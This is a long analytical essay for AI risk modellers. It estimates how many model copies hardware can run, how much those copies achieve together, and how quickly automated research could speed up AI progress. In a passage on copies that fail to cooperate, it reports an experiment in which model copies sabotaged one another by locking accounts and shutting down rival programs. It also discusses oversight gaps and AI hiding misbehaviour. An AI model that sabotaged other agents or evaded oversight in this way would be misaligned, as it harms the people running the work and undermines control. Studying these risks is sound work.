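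Karnofsky expects copies to increase their own numbers by earning money to rent more hardware and by finding ways to use hardware more efficiently. While memory is scarce, renting more hardware would mostly take chips from other users, so it would raise the worldwide number of copies slowly until manufacturers could build more factories. Better software would raise the number immediately.

Epoch AI found that, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, software and hardware improvements have together cut the cost of reaching a given score by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. If that continues, and the hardware needed falls as fast as the cost, chips that can run a million copies of today's best model will be able to run 13 million equally able copies in a year.

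This figure applies to a fixed level of ability. It doesn't imply that a company will be able to run 13 times as many copies of whatever its best model is next year, because that model may well be larger and more expensive to run. The figure also includes the effect of cheaper chips, so multiplying it by the full growth in computing capacity would count some of the hardware improvement twice.

### More copies, faster copies or longer thinking

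A fixed amount of hardware produces a limited number of tokens a second. Its owner can divide them among more copies, give them to fewer copies that work faster, or let each copy write more tokens before it answers. Models often reason at length in writing before they act, which usually improves the result. The table starts from the 5 million copies in the worked example, which together write 500 million tokens a second.

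| Choice | Copies | Tokens per second each | Tokens per task | Time per task | Tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 million | 100 | 100,000 | 17 minutes | 432 million |
| More copies | 14 million | 35 | 100,000 | 48 minutes | 432 million |
| Faster copies | 2.3 million | 216 | 100,000 | 8 minutes | 432 million |
| Longer thinking | 5 million | 100 | 1 million | 2 h 47 min | 43 million |

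The third row is too generous, because fast copies use hardware inefficiently. When a rack serves many copies at once, it can fetch the model's parameters once for all of them. In Epoch AI's theoretical model of the GB200 rack, writing 1,000 tokens for one user with a short request takes 0.87 seconds, and writing 1,000 tokens for each of 870 users takes 1.3 seconds. The rack's total output rises about 580-fold while each user's speed falls by a third. Beyond about 870 users, the chips are calculating all the time, so each additional user slows the rest and total output stays the same.

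Real systems are slower, and the balance differs for every model. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, calculates the fastest speed a developer can achieve at each cost per token, given limits on computation, memory and communication between chips. The main consequence for a risk model is that many slow copies are much cheaper than a few very fast ones producing the same total output. Slow copies would suit probing a hundred thousand websites for weaknesses, but an intruder trying to stay ahead of a security team would need fast ones.

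Comparisons with human speed also have to account for how many tokens a model uses on a task. Epoch AI assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which is about 8 tokens a second. A copy running at 100 tokens a second would generate tokens 12 times as fast. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on METR tasks that take people an hour, compared with 30,000 for a person at Epoch's rate. At 100 tokens a second, it would finish such a task in between 17 minutes and nearly three hours, so it would work at between about a third of a person's speed and 3.6 times that speed.

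Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models wrote about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. If each token were worth one human token, that would match about 80 million people. Using the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for METR's tasks instead gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two approaches to reach its estimate of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million. These figures count working time and don't measure how much a group that size would achieve together.

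### Amodei's country of 50 million

Amodei gives inconsistent speeds. He defines powerful AI as a system that can work at 10 to 100 times human speed, but in his thought experiment about a country of 50 million geniuses, he describes AI as "hundreds of times faster than humans" and gives the country only a tenfold advantage. In his definition, he also mentions only "millions" of copies, a number he says matches the computing clusters projected for about 2027.

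The differences in speed greatly affect how much hardware the country would need. The table sets human speed at 8.3 tokens a second and uses the formula's middle assumptions, which are generous for the most capable models.

| Speed of 50 million copies | Tokens per second each | H100-equivalents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times human | 83 | 4 million |
| 100 times human | 830 | 42 million |
| 200 times human | 1,700 | 84 million |

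Current systems commonly reach ten times human speed, measured in tokens, and the single-user run in Morph's list reached about 26 times. A hundred times human speed would need much faster hardware or a smaller model, and the formula's 20% utilization would probably be too high at that speed. A modeller who combines "50 million copies" from one sentence with "hundreds of times faster" from another therefore assumes at least 20 times as much hardware as Amodei's ten-to-one ratio requires.

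Fifty million agents running the most capable models would use at least 29% of the AI hardware that Li and Bye project for 2025 to 2027. On their low estimate, even all of that hardware would not be enough. OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's running AI hardware at the end of 2025. A company with 15% of the projected total could run 5 to 26 million such agents, which supports Amodei's "millions" but not his 50 million.

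His larger number becomes easier to reach once the first such system exists. If the cost of a given level of ability kept falling 13-fold a year, 50 million equally capable copies would need only 2% to 12% of the same hardware a year later. One large company could then run them all if it turned away most of its customers.

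## Estimating what many copies achieve together

Five million agents run by one company could be equivalent to millions of human experts for some kinds of work and to fewer than ten for others.

Forecasters often estimate how many people's work AI copies could match by counting tokens alone. The 2024 essay *From AGI to Superintelligence*, from Situational Awareness, predicted that the hardware of 2027 would run "perhaps 100 million human-researcher-equivalents". The calculation assumes that people think at 100 tokens a minute. At the 500 tokens a minute that Epoch AI assumes, the same hardware would match only 20 million people. Neither figure accounts for the output lost when copies duplicate each other's work, wait for each other or all make the same mistake. How much is lost depends on whether the copies work on separate problems, make repeated attempts at one problem, or build one thing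 together.

### Separate problems

When problems have nothing to do with each other, output grows almost in proportion to the number of copies, and the conversion is simple:

effective workforce = copies × (tasks a copy gets right per day / tasks an expert gets right per day)

Suppose that each copy attempts ten tasks a day and gets half of them right, while an expert attempts four and gets 90% right. A copy then completes 5 tasks a day and an expert 3.6, so 1,000 copies do the work of about 1,400 experts. This estimate assumes that failures have no consequences and that the user can tell which answers are right.

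OpenAI's October mathematics release comes close to this case, since OpenAI mostly gave its model a single prompt for each of roughly 4,000 problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If the failures took as long, all the attempts together took about 12,000 hours. That would be 500 days if the sessions ran one at a time, but 4,000 simultaneous sessions could have proved the same theorems in an afternoon. The extra copies would have saved time without making the model more likely to solve a given problem.

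Parallel copies would not have saved time for the people who read the results. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising OpenAI described the papers as "the beginning, not the completion". At two working days per paper, one expert would need nearly six years to read all 722.

Parallel copies can also run out of problems to solve. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares two ways of using Claude models to find security bugs in open-source software. In one, agents worked independently, each on an assigned piece of core code. In the other, a swarm of 45 agents shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and chose where to look across 15 projects. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the independent agents found 21 bugs using 6.5 million tokens, and the swarm found 266 using 27 million. The swarm found about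 three times as many bugs per token, but roughly half of its bugs were outside the core code, where the independent agents didn't search. On core code alone, the two methods seemed comparable.

The swarm found 12 of the independent agents' 21 bugs. If it found a similar share of all the bugs in the core code that such an AI model can detect, it had already found more than half of them, so ten times as many agents could not have found ten times as many bugs there. The true share is probably lower, because both methods tend to find the easy bugs. Still, anyone who models cyberattacks and assumes that output grows in proportion to the number of copies should check that there is enough unsearched code.

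### Repeated attempts at one problem

An attacker who needs one particular result can set many copies to work on it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 100 make it practically certain. But copies of one model have the same training, so if one copy fails at a problem, the next is more likely to fail too.

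A simple way to represent this is to suppose that the model has a blind spot covering a share c of problems, which no copy can solve however often it tries. On the rest, attempts are independent. To keep the average success rate at p, each attempt on a solvable problem must succeed with probability p/(1 − c). The chance of at least one success becomes

(1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p/(1 − c))^k],

which can never exceed 1 − c. The table uses p = 10% and c = 60%. The last column divides the attempts equally between two models of the same ability whose blind spots are unrelated.

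| Attempts | Independent | One model with a blind spot | Two models with unrelated blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 38% | 52% |
| 100 | Practically certain | 40% | 64% |
| 10,000 | Practically certain | 40% | 64% |

Five independent attempts would have a 41% chance of success, so in this example ten thousand copies of one model are no more likely to succeed than five people who think independently. Human experts also share blind spots, and a fair comparison would correct for that. Once the first hundred copies have failed, adding a second model helps far more than adding another 9,900 copies of the first.

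There is good evidence that copies behave alike, but it doesn't give a value for c. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of a model on one task usually end the same way. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, Anthropic asked the agents in a swarm to build impressive things individually, and over half of them chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects hit similar failures, even though they could talk to each other. These experiments mostly measure how similar the copies' choices are, and copies that choose alike might still make different mistakes on a hard proof. A modeller can estimate c by running a model a hundred times on each of a set of problems with known answers and counting the problems it never solves.

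Different prompts, tools and starting information should make attempts less alike. Anthropic expects more variety among agents in ordinary use, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models. However, a group benefits from variety only if it keeps the unusual answer when that answer is right. In *Why one AI is better than four*, Azhar and Warren (2026) report that when they blended several models' answers, the blend kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from only one model.

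### Recognizing the right answer

All these figures assume that somebody can pick out the successful attempt. Suppose instead that 1% of attempts are right and that a checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones, so only 17% of the accepted answers are right. A million attempts would give the same percentage and a hundred times as many answers for an expert to review.

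Where no checker exists, the copies can vote, but voting strengthens any tendency they share, including a tendency to be wrong. If each copy has a 60% chance of choosing the better of two options and the copies err independently, a majority of 101 copies will be right 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right 2% of the time.

Mathematics avoids this difficulty because programs such as Lean can check a proof once someone has written it in the program's language. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem, but that is far less work than checking the proof. Breaking into computer systems also avoids the difficulty. But someone who has a thousand copies each draft a strategy for a coup has no quick way to choose the best one.

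### The Navier–Stokes swarm

The most impressive achievement of a large group of agents so far is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, agents running an unreleased OpenAI model proved that a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians had not known for about 90 years whether this could happen, and the question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize.

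OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, and GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

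The effort combined repeated attempts with joint work, and people directed it throughout. OpenAI began with all the open Millennium problems and some easier problems. For Navier–Stokes, it told some groups of agents to look for a proof that flows stay smooth and others to look for a breakdown. Nearly 100 agents then settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the new result to build on. Staff also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used the company's coding agent to combine the best insights and shared them with the groups. Partway through, they switched the agents to a better version of the model.

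OpenAI reports 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens for this problem. If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, each would have written 13 million tokens and sent a message about every 20 minutes. The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens per message, so they did a lot of work between exchanges. At GPT-5's rate of token use on METR's tasks, 130 billion tokens would correspond to 65 to 650 years of human work. But the calculation doesn't give an effective workforce, because nobody knows how many mathematicians would have solved the problem in that many years.

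Without a run with fewer agents for comparison, it is unclear how much the number of agents contributed, as opposed to a much stronger model, the earlier result and the staff's guidance. Using more agents certainly saved time. If 100 agents could have found the proof with the same total effort, they would have needed about a year. Having many agents also let OpenAI try both answers and several problems at once, which mattered because it didn't know in advance which would work. It is unknown whether 100 agents could have found the proof at all, although their success on the related problem makes it more plausible.

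### Joint work on one project

Many projects contain steps that have to happen in order. If a share s of the work is sequential and N copies divide the rest perfectly, they finish faster than a single copy by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It caps the gain at 1/s, however many copies there are.

| Sequential share of the work | 10 copies | 100 copies | 10,000 copies |
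|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times as fast | 50 times | 99 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times as fast | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times as fast | 2 times | 2 times |

Copies that each work faster than a person can exceed the cap, because they also shorten the sequential steps. If a tenth of a project is sequential, 10,000 copies at ten times human speed could finish it about 100 times as fast as one person, whereas any number of people at ordinary speed could finish it at most ten times as fast. In such cases no human headcount is equivalent, so a modeller should state how long the project would take instead of giving a headcount.

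Coordination also limits how much extra copies help. Suppose each additional copy adds a small amount c to the total time, measured as a fraction of the time one copy would take alone. If s is the share of the work that can't be divided, N copies take s + (1 − s)/N + cN, which is lowest when N is the square root of (1 − s)/c. With s at 10% and c at 0.1%, the fastest group has 30 copies and works about six times as fast as one copy, while a group of 900 would be no faster than one.

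Experiments with real agents show that using several can improve or worsen performance, depending on the task. In Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, multi-agent systems outperformed a single agent by 57% to 81% on financial analysis, according to The Decoder. Different agents could examine sales, costs and market data at the same time and then merge their results. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, every multi-agent arrangement did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Each crafting step changes the materials available for the next, so the work is hard to divide among agents.

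Thomson Reuters describes an experiment in which each agent saw a different piece of a flag. Accuracy peaked at around 16 agents and fell as the researchers increased the number to 128, even though the larger groups had more information between them. The researchers had expected accuracy to rise with the size of the group and then level off. *Do More Agents Help?* also reports diminishing returns followed by decline, and finds that the best number of agents depends on the type of task.

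In a larger test of joint work, Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. The agents submitted changes to a shared codebase, and other agents had to merge them. Swarms of 80 submitted 876 changes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Claude Opus 4.6 but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Swarms running Claude Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely by keeping each agent to its own files. Only agents running Claude Sonnet 5 shared files and still merged most of their work. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad. Counting submitted changes would overstate what the older models achieved, because most of those changes never reached the game.

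Coordination also uses hardware. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* says that multi-agent systems typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The agents duplicate background material, send each other messages and summarize their work for handovers. On a fixed stock of chips, this leaves less capacity for the task itself.

### When the facts are scattered

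A group may hold all the information it needs and still decide badly. Anthropic tested this with a design from social psychology called a hidden profile. Four agents discuss a decision, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, then vote between two options. The facts all four share favour the worse option, but each agent also has facts the others lack, and together these show that the other option is better. Anthropic ran the test 400 times for each model.

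For most models, groups of agents chose correctly in 17% to 36% of runs. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so discussion usually left the groups with the answer that the shared facts suggested. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 were right in about 85% of runs, still less often than the single agent.

*HiddenBench (2025)* found the same weakness in an earlier generation of models. Groups answered correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the information, and larger groups did worse. Because the tasks differ, the scores don't show exactly how much models have improved, but Anthropic's results for most of its models suggest that the weakness persisted for at least a year.

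Giving all the facts to one agent solves this problem for a hiring decision, but not when the facts would fill thousands of books, or when agents gather them in different places and can't share them freely. The test is therefore most relevant to large projects, which are also where people propose using large swarms. However, the behavior of small groups may not predict that of large ones. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction between models can magnify their biases, create new ones or overturn their individual preferences, and that these effects change nonlinearly as the group grows.

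### Naam's case that more agents add speed but little ability

Naam, who thinks benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work, argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that adding agents can solve many problems sooner but does little to make harder problems solvable. In the experiments he cites, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. He contrasts these results with studies of AI research in which many parallel agents produce large gains. Without a breakthrough in how agents divide problems, he doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest ones.

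The blind-spot calculation gives one reason to expect this pattern. Extra copies quickly solve what the model can solve and then add nothing. Naam also allows that some problems may be hard to divide among agents, in which case better coordination wouldn't help much.

According to Naam, token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If experiments grew as a fixed power of tokens, the exponent would be about 0.1, and a millionfold increase in tokens would increase the number of experiments less than fourfold.

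That reading is too pessimistic, because people were running experiments too. Suppose that agents at first contributed 0.5% as much as the human researchers, and that their contribution then grew 124-fold, in exact proportion to tokens. It would have reached 62% of the human contribution, and total output would have risen 1.6-fold. A 124-fold rise in tokens and a 1.6-fold rise in output are therefore consistent with no diminishing returns, if the agents' initial contribution was small enough. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human work, so under these assumptions an agent contributed about a fifth as much per day as a researcher.

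Experiments also need chips, which extra agents don't provide. OpenAI names computing power as one limit on its research and says that the tasks hardest to automate will increasingly hold it back. The 1.6-fold figure may therefore reflect a shortage of chips, or of people to decide what to test, more than how well agents work together. It also counts experiments without measuring their value, which could have risen or fallen. The figure is good evidence that a huge increase in AI activity can produce a small increase in research output, but it can't show how much an extra agent would add in a project that doesn't need scarce hardware.

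Naam admits that he has less experimental data than he would like and that the diminishing returns may change. One of his charts extends curves from small experiments to a billion agents, which is especially uncertain given the nonlinear effects that Flint et al. found. The Navier–Stokes proof is a possible but inconclusive counterexample to his view, since OpenAI never tried the same model in a small group. His argument is most convincing for a fixed model working on one hard problem, and less so against a risk model in which the harm consists of many moderately difficult tasks and the attacker needs only speed.

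### What copies can do that employees cannot

Comparisons with human teams can also understate what many copies of a model can achieve together. A firm that wants 1,000 specialists has to find or train each of them, which may take years. Once a developer has trained one model to do the job, every copy has the skill. OpenAI could start thousands of agents and finish with them within days, while no university could hire and dismiss 10,000 mathematicians that quickly.

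Copies also allow kinds of organization that people can't use. An agent that has spent a day learning how a large program works can be copied into a hundred agents that all know it, without the briefing new employees need. Anthropic notes that users can copy or repurpose an agent at will. A lead agent can also create helpers for a single question. In Anthropic's research product, the lead agent plans the work and has several agents search at once. When OpenAI had a better version of its model, it could upgrade every agent in the middle of the project without losing what the agents had learned about it.

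Some of these advantages increase the risk of shared errors. A hundred copies of an experienced agent share its misunderstandings, so copying suits work where the agent's approach is known to be sound. Starting fresh agents with different information takes more resources but gives more independent attempts.

Copies may also fail to cooperate, even when they are identical. Anthropic gave three copies of one model conflicting instructions, each to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies treated the interference as deliberate and began sabotaging one another's work, in some cases by locking accounts or using scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or was never resolved, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

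That difference supports another reply to Naam, that results from today's models may not carry over to better ones. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that many multi-agent systems depend on elaborate prompts and that developers will increasingly train models to cooperate. Mythos 5's scores on the hidden-profile test and Sonnet 5's shared code show that newer models can be much better at cooperating. But Anthropic does not expect the failures to disappear on their own, and found that the models best at carrying out tasks were not always the best at settling conflicts. Training could also leave a project with just as many steps that must be done one after another. A modeller should forecast better coordination separately, with its own date and evidence, rather than assume it comes with expert-level skill.

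### What a million copies are worth

The table applies the methods above to a million copies. Each copy takes as long as an expert on a task but gets 50% of tasks right, compared with the expert's 90%. For the single hard problem, the table uses the earlier 10% success rate and 60% blind spot.

| Work | Calculation | Value of a million copies |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks that are easy to check | 1,000,000 × 0.5/0.9 | 560,000 experts |
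| The same, if coordination takes three to ten times as many tokens | 560,000 divided by 3 to 10 | 56,000 to 190,000 experts |
| One hard problem | At most a 40% chance of success | About five independent attempts |
| One project, a tenth of it sequential, with no coordination costs | 1/0.1 | Ten times as fast as one copy |
| The same project, if each agent adds a thousandth to the time | Best group size is 30 | Six times as fast as one copy, with the rest idle |

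Models of economic growth usually use a single exponent, λ, in place of these rows, which is convenient for a whole research field but hides differences between tasks. For a particular harm, it's better to list the steps and estimate how much extra copies would help with each one. An attack might begin by searching a hundred thousand websites for weaknesses, which copies can do independently, and then depend on getting into one well-defended network, where copies of the same model may all fail. Many copies would make the search very fast but could leave the chance of getting into that network almost unchanged.

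## Estimating the speed of AI progress

In many risk models, the copies first work on AI research. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, and those help to build still better ones, progress could speed up without any extra effort from people. This feedback is called recursive self-improvement, but the term is used in different ways. METR researchers Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham observe in a July note (METR, 2026) that some writers use it for any such feedback, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for growth that needs no people. Whitfill and Cunningham prefer to ask how strong the feedback is, and whether it is strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

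### Less time to notice, test and respond

Some responses to a dangerous capability take a fixed amount of calendar time. Suppose a government needs nine months to find out what new AI systems can do, write a rule and bring it into force. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow nearly sixfold in those nine months. If AI progressed twice as fast, they would grow 32-fold, and the rule would apply to systems far more capable than those its drafters had studied.

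*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem inside AI companies, an "oversight gap" between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen this gap because automated researchers produce more code and experiments for people to review. A company may also employ fewer human researchers, who lose their detailed knowledge of the systems as they do less of the work. Each decision to train a new model also has higher stakes if the next model is a bigger jump. But automation could also narrow the gap, since AI can help with reviewing and leaves more extensive logs than human researchers do.

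The danger therefore depends on whether safety research and defences speed up as much as everything else. Chan and colleagues think safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour.

Toby Ord adds two concerns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). A single AI system with its own aims could corrupt every system it helps to build. Rapid progress would also widen the gap in ability between the leading AI and a rival a few months behind. If the pace doubled, a six-month lead would represent as much progress as a one-year lead did before. This wider gap makes it more likely that one winner takes everything.

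### The research equation

Most recent models of this feedback adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In words, the growth rate of software efficiency equals a constant, times research effort raised to the power λ, times the current level of efficiency raised to the power −β:

g = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, how much AI work a given amount of computing power yields, and g is its growth rate. L is research effort and δ is a constant. The parallelization penalty λ accounts for duplicated work and coordination. β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find.

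If a fixed number of people do the research, L stays the same while A rises, so progress slows down. The situation changes once AI does all of it. Research effort is then the computing power assigned to research, C, times the efficiency with which AI uses it, so L = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives

g = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β).

Doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also makes the next improvement harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ/β is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner, even without more chips. If λ/β is below 1, progress slows unless C keeps growing.

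The table shows how long ten doublings of efficiency, about a thousandfold gain, would take if the first doubling took three months and the number of chips stayed fixed.

| λ | β | λ/β | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 10 months | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 months | 2 years 6 months |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 7 weeks | 1 year 10 months |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 19 days | 1 year 4 months |

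Progress does not change abruptly when the ratio crosses 1. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an economists' column in World Commerce Review, similarly argues that feedback just above the threshold for the whole economy could take many decades to show its effects. A ratio below 1 can still allow very rapid progress for a few years. For a risk model, the time AI takes to reach a dangerous level of ability matters more than whether the ratio exceeds 1.

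When λ/β exceeds 1, the equation also implies infinite efficiency at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. He emphasizes the generation time, which is the time between one AI system and its improved successor. Unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero, efficiency can't approach infinity by a finite date, however large each improvement is. If training a new model takes three months, there can be at most four generations a year, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

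However, the equation covers only efficiency gains, which give a company more AI labour of the same quality. AI systems could also make their successors more intelligent, so Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound.

### Where the three assumptions enter

The expertise assumption determines how much of L comes from AI. Suppose human and AI effort add up and AI supplies a share s of the total. The smaller s is, the less L grows when the AI workforce doubles, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes s × λ/β > 1. With λ/β at 1.5, AI would have to supply more than two thirds of the effective research effort. If AI systems have weak judgment and people still have to choose the research directions, s stays lower.

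The planning assumption specifies how long AI can work before a person has to step in. An AI that needs a human decision every two days will spend much of its time waiting, however fast it works in between.

The number of copies enters through C × A, and the exponent λ reduces its effect. A workforce 1,000 times as large provides about 32 times the effective effort if λ is 0.5 (1,000^0.5), and about 8 times if λ is 0.3. These gains apply only to work that extra researchers can speed up. If a fifth of the work can't be sped up, the total gain cannot exceed a factor of five.

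| Change | Speedup with λ = 0.5 | Speedup with λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times the workforce, all work can speed up | 32 | 8 |
| 1,000 times the workforce, a fifth of the work can't speed up | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 times the workforce, a fifth can't speed up | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 times the workforce, a tenth can't speed up | 7.8 | 4.7 |

When λ is 0.5, halving the part that can't speed up helps far more than multiplying the workforce by another thousand, but the two changes help equally when λ is 0.3.

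These figures assume that the larger workforce consists of more copies at the same speed. The parallelization penalty is smaller if the copies are also faster, because speeding up a researcher doesn't add duplicated work. At λ = 0.5, ten times as many copies, each working 100 times as fast, would provide about 316 times the effective effort, compared with 32 times for 1,000 times as many copies at the original speed. However, faster thinking doesn't make experiments finish sooner.

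### The speedup in AI 2027

The fourfold speedup from automated coders in *AI 2027* makes sense if bottlenecks limit progress more than diminishing returns do. If OpenBrain previously had 1,000 programmers, automated coders equal to 50,000 people working at 30 times normal speed would increase its coding effort 1,500-fold. For diminishing returns alone to keep the speedup to fourfold, λ would have to be about 0.19. Alternatively, if coding took up three quarters of the time in each research project, doing it instantly would speed up research fourfold, and no number of coders could speed it up further.

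By September 2027 in the story, the copies do ten times as much work as the automated coders did in March, and they choose experiments better than any human. Algorithmic progress is about 50 times as fast as it would be without AI, and a shortage of computing power for experiments keeps it from going faster. With λ at 0.5, ten times the labour would raise a fourfold speedup to only about 13-fold. The rest must come from the skill the earlier copies lacked, so even in this scenario the breadth of the copies' expertise matters at least as much as their number.

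The low speedup in March also fits what AI researchers expected. The scenario's creators asked some of them how much faster their research would go with many AI helpers but no extra computing power, and most said only somewhat faster.

So far, AI progress has been slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted on most measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the scenario's quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of humans, during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

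### Whether a shortage of chips stops the acceleration

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. A company that suddenly had a million automated researchers would not have a million times as many chips for their experiments, and running the researchers would use some of the chips it had.

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that this needn't stop an acceleration. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Automated researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small models.

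Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett were more sceptical in a 2025 article for Epoch AI. They argued that research needs experiments as well as thinking, so automating only the thinking brings limited gains. Chan and colleagues cite their work and accept that scarce computing power could reduce the acceleration, but they find at least some speedup plausible.

Economists express this disagreement through the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour and chips have an elasticity above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, research output has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. The standard formula is

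output = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). The table gives both inputs equal weight and shows the effect of a thousandfold increase in labour with the same chips. It leaves out the parallelization penalty.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
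| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 32 times | None |
| 2 | 266 times | None |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour could readily replace computing power in the basic version of their model, but not in the version that allows for the growing size of the best AI models.

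The estimate therefore depends mainly on whether useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best models. If small ones are enough, better software keeps reducing the compute each experiment needs, as Davidson expects, but if researchers have to test ideas at close to full scale, each test needs more compute as models grow. This is hard to settle from past data, because companies have added researchers and chips together, and nobody has observed a company increase its research labour a thousandfold while its supply of chips stayed the same.

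By July 2026, Whitfill and Cunningham had considered a longer list of possible bottlenecks, including training data and the chips needed to run AI researchers. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of them and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The question is still open, so a careful modeller would run the calculation with elasticities above and below 1.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

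The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training, staffing and the use of AI.

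METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably had a large influence in late 2025.

The main public evidence is a set of scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

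Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, explaining that confidential details might help rival developers speed up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

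The public figure depends on the method. Other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

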